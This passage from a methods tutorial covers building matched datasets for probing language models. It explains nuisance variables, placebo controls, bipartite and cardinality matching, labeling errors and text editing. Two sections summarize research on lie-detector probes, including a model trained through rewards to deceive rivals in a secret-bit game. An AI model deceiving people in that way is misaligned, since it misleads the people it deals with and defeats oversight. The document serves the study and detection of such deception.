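In simulations without any contamination, this rule raised a false alarm in 3% of cases when the surface classifier had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe outperformed it more easily. Subtracting a length-and-topic classifier's accuracy from a probe's and treating the difference as the concept's share can mislead in the same way.

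Braun replaced the subtraction with a comparison across layers. The method takes a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies at all layers, with weights w that add up to zero, so that any constant baseline cancels. It then subtracts the same sum for a placebo comparison:

T = Σ w_ℓ ( A_ℓ − A_ℓ^placebo )

A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. For the placebo, Braun split unseen questions into two groups that were about as easy to tell apart at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference sets. At that layer the model has not yet processed the text, so only surface differences can separate the groups. Unlike ordinary matching, which makes two groups alike, this procedure creates a second pair of groups that differ by about as much as the first.

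Results on real models were mostly negative. On WikiMIA, which separates members from non-members by date, the surface classifier alone was about 86% accurate, and the method gave no verdict. Four comparisons on well-matched data from Pythia's training corpus showed no contamination.

The most informative experiment used a model whose developers had inserted a random part of a benchmark into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Because the inserted questions were chosen at random, the surface classifier was only 51% accurate. One of four tests appeared to detect the inserted questions (p = 0.0075), but it was for those inserted 7 times, not 50. Braun then found that the placebo adjustment varied more across random splits than the rest of the test did. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. None of the tests therefore showed contamination, even in this model, where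 it was known to exist. A control built from one random matched split can add more noise than the bias it removes, so repeating the split several times is safer.

#### Reassigning words by bipartite matching

The third control comes from Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They trained one copy of a small language model, the teacher, to write better code. They then had it choose between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", in prompts where the original model had almost no preference. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, only on the resulting 5,664 pairs of prompt and chosen word. The student solved 51.2% of the programming tasks in HumanEval+, although those pairs contained no code.

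The student might have improved by practicing on such prompts or by seeing certain words more often. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues trained a control student on the same prompts and the same words, but moved many of the words to different prompts. A word could go only to a prompt that had offered it. Suppose three prompts offer "jacket" or "tie", "apple" or "jacket", and "tie" or "apple", and the teacher chose "jacket", "apple" and "tie". The control data could pair them with "tie", "jacket" and "apple" instead, which still uses each word once but never matches the teacher's choice.

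Assigning items of one kind to items of another under such restrictions is called *bipartite matching*. Zhang and colleagues added two conditions. Among prompts where the original model was about equally undecided, the control words had to contradict that model's preference as often as the teacher's words did. Exactly half of the control words had to agree with the teacher. An integer program, a standard optimization method for yes-or-no decisions, finds an assignment that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists.

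The control student solved 45.9% of the tasks, 5.3 percentage points fewer (95% interval 1.2 to 9.6). The difference averaged 4.8 points across five repetitions with new prompts and teachers. A plain shuffle of the teacher's choices gave nearly the same difference, 5.0 points, so the elaborate matching mainly helped rule out word frequency as an explanation.

The main comparison did not involve a probe, but the same idea can be applied to one. A researcher could shuffle a dataset's labels among texts with the same length, topic and negation, then train a probe on the shuffled labels. These labels would keep their original relation to the nuisance variables but carry no other information about the concept, so the probe's accuracy would show how well it can predict the labels from the nuisance variables alone. He and colleagues used a shuffle of this kind as one of their controls.

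### Spurious correlations in lie detectors

Training data for lie detectors contain nuisances that are harder to see than negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work that are meant to detect false or deceptive statements. Three language models answered questions such as whether the Earth is round, once as a normal assistant and once as someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther.

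Most probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones reasonably well. But all the true answers followed the assistant instruction and all the false ones followed a role-play instruction, so a probe could have succeeded by recognizing the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both the true and the false answers after the same role-play instruction. This amounts to exact matching of the test set on the instruction.

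They also built tests that each made truth conflict with one suspected nuisance. In the test for compliance, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 mean the probe ranks false answers as more truthful.

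| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false factual statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| A truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
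| Factual statements plus forced false answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Of these probes, the fourth is the closest to one trained on matched pairs, because each truthful reply in its training data has a dishonest counterpart with exactly the same prompt. As one would hope, it was almost unaffected when the instructions were made the same. But it did worst of all the probes on the compliance test, despite a training set of almost 130,000 replies, because compliance could still vary with truth after the prompts were matched.

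The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They took simple factual statements, as for the first probe, and added questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so that a false answer followed the instruction and a true one violated it. The new probe also used one more topic than the first, but the added questions are the most plausible reason for the rise from 0.11 to 1.00.

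These additions did not make truth and compliance fully independent. The forced false answers were a third of the data, and in the rest a true answer was also the compliant one. A perfect AUC on the compliance test proves that truth outweighs compliance in the probe's score, but not that the score doesn't depend on compliance, since Klein's s₂ would pass the same test. The list of nuisances is also incomplete. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction.

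### When label and nuisance never vary apart

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes to read the secret bit from the hidden state just before the answer. The nuisance is the answer the model is supposed to give, which coincides with the secret bit in every training example.

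| | Prescribed answer is 1 | Prescribed answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit is 1 | Ally | Rival |
| Secret bit is 0 | Rival | Ally |

With allies alone, the secret bit and the prescribed answer always match, so two of the four cells are empty. Probes trained to find either one receive identical labels and are therefore the same probe. With rivals alone, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe's AUC for one is 1 minus its AUC for the other.

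For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained the information. Someone who took the first probe for a truth detector might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the information. Jayabahu notes that the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a retained copy.

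Matching, weighting and erasure can't repair the ally data, because they only rework existing examples, and the prescribed answer agrees with the secret bit in all of them. If we used exact matching or CEM on the prescribed answer, each cell would contain a single class and every example would be discarded. Every propensity score would be 0 or 1. Weighting can't fill an empty cell, and erasing the prescribed answer would also erase the secret bit.

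A larger sample or a better test set of the same kind would not expose the problem either. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. One was trained with the same version of the instructions as the test, and the other with a different version. On the same rival conversations, the first had an AUC of 0.08 and the second 0.99. When the nuisance coincides completely with the target property, a probe may still follow the property, but the data cannot show which of the two it follows.

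The solution is to add examples that fill the empty cells, as Jayabahu did with the rival conversations. However, the mixed probe also had more training examples than the ally probe, 700 instead of 350. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

Adding rivals also introduces a new attribute, the speaker's role. If allies and rivals are equally common, the secret bit is independent of the role and independent of the prescribed answer, but the two together determine it. A prescribed 1 means a secret 1 for an ally and a secret 0 for a rival. Exact matching on both attributes would again delete every example. A linear probe with access only to these two attributes couldn't use their combination to predict the secret bit, but a more flexible probe could.

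In natural text, two attributes that tend to occur together usually also occur apart. In the BiasBios data, 9% of the nurses are men, so a researcher who wants 500 biographies of male nurses needs a pool of about 5,600 nurses. Collecting that many is laborious but possible, so Klein could decorrelate gender and occupation by sampling alone. If the collection contained no male nurses, somebody would have to write their biographies or edit existing ones. The forced false answers in the lie-detector study served the same purpose, because a true answer to an ordinary factual statement was never disobedient.

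## How to build a matched probing dataset

To build a matched dataset from ordinary texts, a researcher must make several decisions that the matching algorithms do not make. The 1,000 invented reviews can illustrate these decisions, with topic added as a third attribute and length measured more finely.

### Deciding which attributes are nuisances

One way to decide whether an attribute is a nuisance is to ask whether a careful reader would still give the text the same label if only that attribute changed. Topic and length are clearly nuisances for sentiment labels by this test, because people praise and condemn both books and films, briefly or at length.

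Negation is harder to handle because removing "not" can change the meaning. One edit that Klein used changed "I had not received the driver cd" to "I had failed to receive" it, which kept the complaint. But deleting "not" from "the plot was not good" reverses the opinion. The habit of phrasing complaints with "not" instead of "failed" or "bad" is a nuisance, while the effect of "not" on "good" is part of the concept.

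A word list can't separate negation from sentiment. If we balance the number of reviews in each class that contain a listed negation, the negations will still differ between classes, such as "not worth the money" in negative reviews and "couldn't put it down" in positive ones. Balancing these phrases as well would remove the sentiment.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a similar argument about training data for language models in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They discuss a proposal to remove the correlation between each individual word and the label. They warn that full balancing could discard useful signal, and that powerful models would still exploit the small correlations that remained. For example, if "boring" had to be equally common in both classes, the positive class would need many reviews with phrases like "never boring", which few people write.

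The decision also depends on what the probe is for. Someone comparing the opinions of writers with different styles should balance negation, because style shouldn't affect the score. Someone testing whether a model understands "not good" needs texts in which negation and opinion words vary separately ("good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad"). When the choice is unclear, the researcher can build the dataset both ways and report whether the conclusions differ.

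### Measuring the attributes

A program can reliably count words and find negations from a list. In a pilot, the language models that judged the edits missed some real changes, so Klein used the list to confirm that an edit had added or removed a negation.

Labeling topic and sentiment usually requires a classifier or a human reader, and both make mistakes. In one check, Klein asked whether two versions of a restaurant review expressed the same sentiment about the food or the service. One language model agreed with the human majority in 92% of cases and another in 77% to 84%. A single human rater agreed with the majority of the others about 90% of the time.

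A 10% error rate is therefore realistic and enough to undo part of the matching. As in the earlier example, 40% of negative reviews and 70% of positive ones are about books, and the rest are about films. If a classifier mislabels 10% of each group, the labels look like this:

| | 600 negative reviews | 400 positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as books | 252 (216 really about books) | 264 (252 really about books) |
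| Labeled as films | 348 (24 really about books) | 136 (28 really about books) |

Exact matching on these labels gives 252 + 136 = 388 pairs, and the labeled topics balance perfectly. But about 58% of the matched negative reviews and 69% of the positive ones are actually about books. Matching has reduced the original gap of 30 percentage points only to 11, and a balance table based on the labels would not show the remaining gap. The labeling errors also make the match look more successful, because correct labels would have given only 360 pairs.

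The researcher could add a second classifier and keep only the reviews on which the two agree. If the second classifier had the same error rate and made its mistakes independently, the two would agree on 82% of the reviews and be wrong about 1.2% of those, which would reduce the gap to about 1.5 points. Classifiers often share their mistakes, however, so it is safer to label a sample of the matched texts by hand and compare the true topics in the two classes.

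Errors in the class label are most harmful where one class is rare. For example, a combination of attributes might occur in 90 negative reviews and no positive ones. If a sentiment classifier mislabels 10% of them, nine will appear positive, and matching will pair them with nine of the others. Both reviews in each pair are actually negative, so half of the matched texts in this cell have the wrong label, even though the classifier mislabeled only 10% of the reviews.

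### Counting the cells

With correct labels, crossing two topics, the presence or absence of negation, and three length bins gives 12 cells. The counts below add up to the earlier totals for each attribute.

| Topic | Negation | Words | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Yes | Over 200 | 54 | 14 | 14 |
| Books | Yes | 100–200 | 58 | 32 | 32 |
| Books | Yes | Under 100 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
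| Books | No | Over 200 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Books | No | 100–200 | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| Books | No | Under 100 | 60 | 154 | 60 |
| Films | Yes | Over 200 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Films | Yes | 100–200 | 86 | 10 | 10 |
| Films | Yes | Under 100 | 56 | 20 | 20 |
| Films | No | Over 200 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Films | No | 100–200 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Films | No | Under 100 | 84 | 78 | 78 |

Exact matching keeps 292 pairs, or 584 of the 1,000 reviews, only 20 pairs fewer than with the four cells used earlier. With classes of equal size, the best rule for guessing a review's class from its cell would have been right 71% of the time before matching and is no better than chance afterward.

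The sample now has a different make-up.

| | Negative reviews before | Positive reviews before | Both classes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About books | 40% | 70% | 59% |
| With a negation | 64% | 30% | 40% |
| Under 100 words | 40% | 74% | 68% |
| 100–200 words | 30% | 19.5% | 23% |
| Over 200 words | 30% | 6.5% | 9% |

One cell has no positive reviews, so its 90 negative reviews drop out, which are the largest group of negative reviews in the table. Another cell yields only two pairs, too few to show how a probe handles long film reviews that contain no negation.

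### What to do with sparse cells

Wider bins are the simplest remedy. Merging the two upper length bins leaves no cell empty, but it adds only two pairs because few positive film reviews have 100 words or more. It also brings back an imbalance in length, since about 16% of the matched negative reviews would have more than 200 words, compared with 8% of the positive ones.

Dropping an attribute can be worse. Without topic, matching keeps 312 pairs, but 41% of the negative reviews and 71% of the positive ones are about books, so the topic gap is as large as in the raw data. Dropping an attribute makes sense only if it hardly differs between the classes or the researcher doesn't expect it to affect the probe.

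Adding new texts solves the problem directly. Each new positive film review with a negation and more than 200 words would add a pair, up to 90 pairs. To have 20 pairs in every cell, the researcher would need 74 new positive reviews and 12 new negative ones. The dataset would have only 240 pairs, but topic, negation and length would be independent of one another and of the label, which makes their effects easier to test separately.

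If nobody can find or write the missing texts, the researcher can leave the cell empty and report which texts the dataset doesn't cover.

### Selecting texts by optimization

Exact matching balances every combination of attributes, which soon becomes impossible as attributes are added. Zubizarreta, Paredes and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study*, point out that it is often much easier to give two groups similar distributions on each attribute. Their method, *cardinality matching*, selects the largest possible groups that satisfy

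| mean of attribute k in group 1 − mean of attribute k in group 2 | ≤ b_k

for every attribute k. The researcher sets each limit b_k, and an integer program chooses which units to keep. If b_k is zero for a yes-or-no attribute and the groups are equally large, both groups must contain the same number of units with that attribute.

Pairing is a separate, optional step. Zubizarreta and colleagues compared students at for-profit and not-for-profit private high schools in Chile. They selected groups with the same proportion of boys, then paired students by earlier test scores, so a boy could be paired with a girl.

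For the reviews, we can require the two classes to have equal counts for each topic, negation value and length bin. The largest possible selection then has 308 reviews per class, 16 more than with exact matching. But combinations of these attributes are no longer balanced. Every selection of this size has 30 positive film reviews with a negation and only 20 negative ones. We can add a constraint for any combination that matters, but constraining all 12 combinations is the same as exact matching and leaves 292 reviews per class. The method is more useful with many attributes, when exact matching would leave very little data.

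*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) contrasts this approach with minimum-distance matching, which fixes the number of matches in advance and makes them as close as possible. *The Balance-Sample Size Frontier in Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (King, Lucas and Nielsen, 2017) proposes optimizing balance and sample size together, so that researchers can see how much balance would improve as they discard more data.

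The limits need to be tighter for a probe than for a causal study. MatchIt, a package for the statistics language R, has a default limit of 0.05 on the standardized mean difference, according to its manual page *Cardinality Matching*. For negation, that is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points, but 100 independent gaps of this size would let a classifier identify the class about 60% of the time. Because looser limits allow a larger sample, the program doesn't try to make the groups more alike than the limits require. If no selection can meet the limits, MatchIt reports that the problem may be infeasible, and the researcher has to relax the limits or find more texts.

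Optimization also does nothing to balance attributes the researcher leaves out. *Real World Evaluation of Systematic Bias and Balance of Overall Patient Characteristics* (2021) compared cardinality matching with propensity-score matching on medical data. In small samples, the two methods did about equally well overall, and cardinality matching did better when balance requirements were strict. In larger samples, propensity-score matching gave better balance on characteristics that were only indirectly controlled.

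### Programs for matching experimental stimuli

Psycholinguists have faced a similar problem for decades. To test whether people read common words faster than rare ones, for example, they need lists of words that differ in frequency but not in length or number of syllables. Several programs now select such words and can be adapted to longer texts.

Match builds sets of similar items, one from each list, and backtracks to look for better combinations. Users can weight the properties by importance, but MRC CBU Language Wiki's *Match* warns that they must supply correct values for every property. *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* presents SOS, a program that improves the lists by randomly swapping items in and out, automating work that researchers used to do by hand. *Picking Items for Experimental Sets*, by Boland, Bunder and Heathcote, notes that SOS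 is more flexible than Match but doesn't guarantee the best solution, and that Match can find the best solution only through an extremely long search.

Boland and colleagues also show why equal averages are not enough. A list with three words of each length from one to five letters has the same average length as a list of 15 three-letter words. They had earlier used an integer program to match the whole histogram of each attribute. That method treats the difference between four and five syllables the same as the difference between four and seven. Matching cumulative counts fixes this but is harder to compute. In their tests, the best cumulative version found an optimal solution within two hours in 37% of cases, compared with 73% for the best ordinary histogram version.

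*LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) describes a program in which the user splits the items into conditions, sets a tolerance for each property to be controlled, and asks for a number of matched sets. The program draws an item at random, looks for items in the other conditions that fall within the tolerances, and tries another item if it finds none. When Taylor and colleagues used it to recreate the word lists of four published studies, the new lists were matched at least as closely as the originals on every controlled property.

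LexOPS accepts any collection of items with coded properties, so a researcher could use it to split reviews by sentiment while matching topic and negation exactly and length to within 10 words. Unlike fixed bins, this tolerance always allows a 99-word review to match a 101-word one. The negative review could still be the longer one in most pairs, so the researcher should also compare the average lengths of the two groups. Taylor and colleagues warn that matches become hard to find when a controlled property correlates strongly with the property used to split the items.

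#### How much the selection matters

Different selections can satisfy the same constraints yet lead to different conclusions. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, had people identify 1,081 spoken words against background noise. For each of three word properties, the researchers then drew 5,000 pairs of balanced 50-word lists and tested whether the property affected recognition.

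Common words were clearly easier to recognize in the full set, but the difference was significant in only 73% of the selections. The third property, the clustering coefficient, measures how many of a word's similar-sounding neighbors also sound like each other. It had no significant effect in the full set, but it did in 105 selections, 41 in one direction and 64 in the other. Earlier studies that used a single selection had reported an effect.

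Probing datasets usually contain far more than 100 items, so their results should vary less. Drawing several selections with different random seeds and training a probe on each would show how much the results vary. Liben-Nowell and colleagues also showed that someone who knew the recognition scores could select balanced lists to support either conclusion. The researcher should therefore choose the selection rule before seeing any probe results.

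### Why a significance test doesn't prove balance

Many researchers test whether two groups differ significantly on a nuisance attribute and call them matched if they don't. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) surveyed articles in *Brain & Language* for this practice. Of 86 that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of these treated a nonsignificant result as evidence of a match.

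Sassenhagen and Alday object that such a test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, when the researcher already has all the items and wants to know whether these particular items differ. For a probing dataset, the researcher can find out whether negation is more common in the selected negative reviews by counting.

The p-value also depends heavily on sample size. If 12 of 20 negative reviews and 7 of 20 positive ones contain a negation, the gap is 25 percentage points, but an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.11. With 10,000 reviews in each class, a gap of 2 points (42% against 40%) gives a p-value of about 0.004, although that difference would help a classifier very little.

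The problem is worse when the point at which to stop removing items depends on a statistical test. *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (Kiss, Gorman and van Santen, 2021) describes methods that remove items step by step until the groups meet a statistical criterion the user chooses. If that criterion is a nonsignificant difference, removing items can satisfy it just by shrinking the sample. Snoek and colleagues used this kind of criterion in their brain-size study.

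Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching to a reasonable degree and reporting averages, variances and standardized differences. They also recommend using larger samples and adding the nuisance variables to the final statistical model. Adding these variables doesn't transfer directly to probing, because a probe is normally trained on hidden states alone. The closest equivalent is to remove the nuisance information from the hidden states before training the probe.

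### Finding texts or editing them

Matched texts usually come from different writers, so they also differ in many unmeasured ways. A *minimal pair* is a text and an edited version that differs from it in only one respect. To fill the empty cell in the example, someone could rewrite long negative film reviews as positive ones about the same film, keeping the length and a negation.

Editing covers more combinations than matching, which can only use existing texts. But the language model that Klein used to edit product reviews declined most often when asked to add "I" or "my" to a review with no natural place for it, so the edited reviews may not be representative of the full set.

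Edited texts can be awkward, whereas matched texts are individually natural, even if the selection as a whole is unusual. Two language models rechecked 50 of Klein's accepted negation edits and rated 36% to 42% of them as wrong or unnatural. Adding a negation caused more errors than removing one, often because the new phrase was weaker, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary".

An edit can also change more than it should. Klein swapped the groups mentioned in online comments, for example replacing gay people with straight people. Two language models checked the swaps and accepted only 13% in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because a swap also changed what the comment claimed. "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" becomes a different accusation if the couple is straight.

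Human editors make mistakes too. Klein examined 529 pairs of original and edited restaurant reviews, deliberately including every known failure. In 89 pairs, a majority of five other people judged that the edit had failed to change the opinion it was meant to change. The two language models together rejected 84% of these failed edits, but also half of the successful ones.

To find out what the checks missed, Klein planted known errors in edits that both models had accepted. At most 10% of the edits with a reversed opinion or a changed occupation passed both models again, compared with 52% to 88% of those with a minor factual change, partly because the rule tolerated small changes. Anyone who relies on automatic checks can test them the same way.

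Much of the effort of editing goes into these checks. Both models accepted only 834 of the 1,427 negation edits that had passed Klein's automatic tests. Matching takes little work per text when the corpus is large and already labeled, but much more when the researcher has to label thousands of texts to find a few in a rare cell.

Editing also introduces a nuisance variable, the editor's style, which a probe may learn to recognize. If all the positive reviews in a cell are edited and all the negative ones are original, a probe can tell the classes apart by style. When both classes contain real texts, the researcher can edit equal numbers from positive to negative and from negative to positive. In a cell with no real positive reviews, the same editor could also reword the negative ones without changing the opinions they express.

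Matching and editing work well together. Matching can supply texts for cells that have enough examples, while editing supplies texts for the remaining cells and provides pairs for testing whether the probe's score changes when only a nuisance variable changes.

### Testing on natural data

A probe that performs well on matched texts may still fail on ordinary ones. The matched reviews in the example include no long film reviews with a negation, although these make up 15% of the original negative class. To test the probe on them, the researcher needs a random sample of the original corpus, set aside before matching. Reporting accuracy for each cell will show where the probe fails.

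This test can't replace the matched one, because a probe that relies on negation can score higher on natural data than it should. A stricter test uses texts in which the usual cues point to the wrong label, as in Klein's conflict score. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what capabilities a user's query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the property in question 79% of the time, while classifiers that saw only the text did so about 62% of the time.

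### A checklist

1. Define the target concept, list the nuisances, and record how you treated borderline cases such as negation.
2. Set aside a random sample of the original corpus.
3. Measure each nuisance, and estimate the error rate in each class from texts labeled by hand.
4. Count the texts in every combination of class and nuisances. Decide whether to fill, merge or leave out the sparse cells.
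5. Fix the selection rule and tolerances, then draw several datasets with different random seeds.
6. Report how often each nuisance occurs in each class, without significance tests. Train a classifier on the nuisances to look for leftover differences.
7. Keep matched pairs and edited versions of the same text in one fold, then train the probe.
8. Test the probe on held-out matched texts, on texts with misleading cues, and on the natural sample from step 2.
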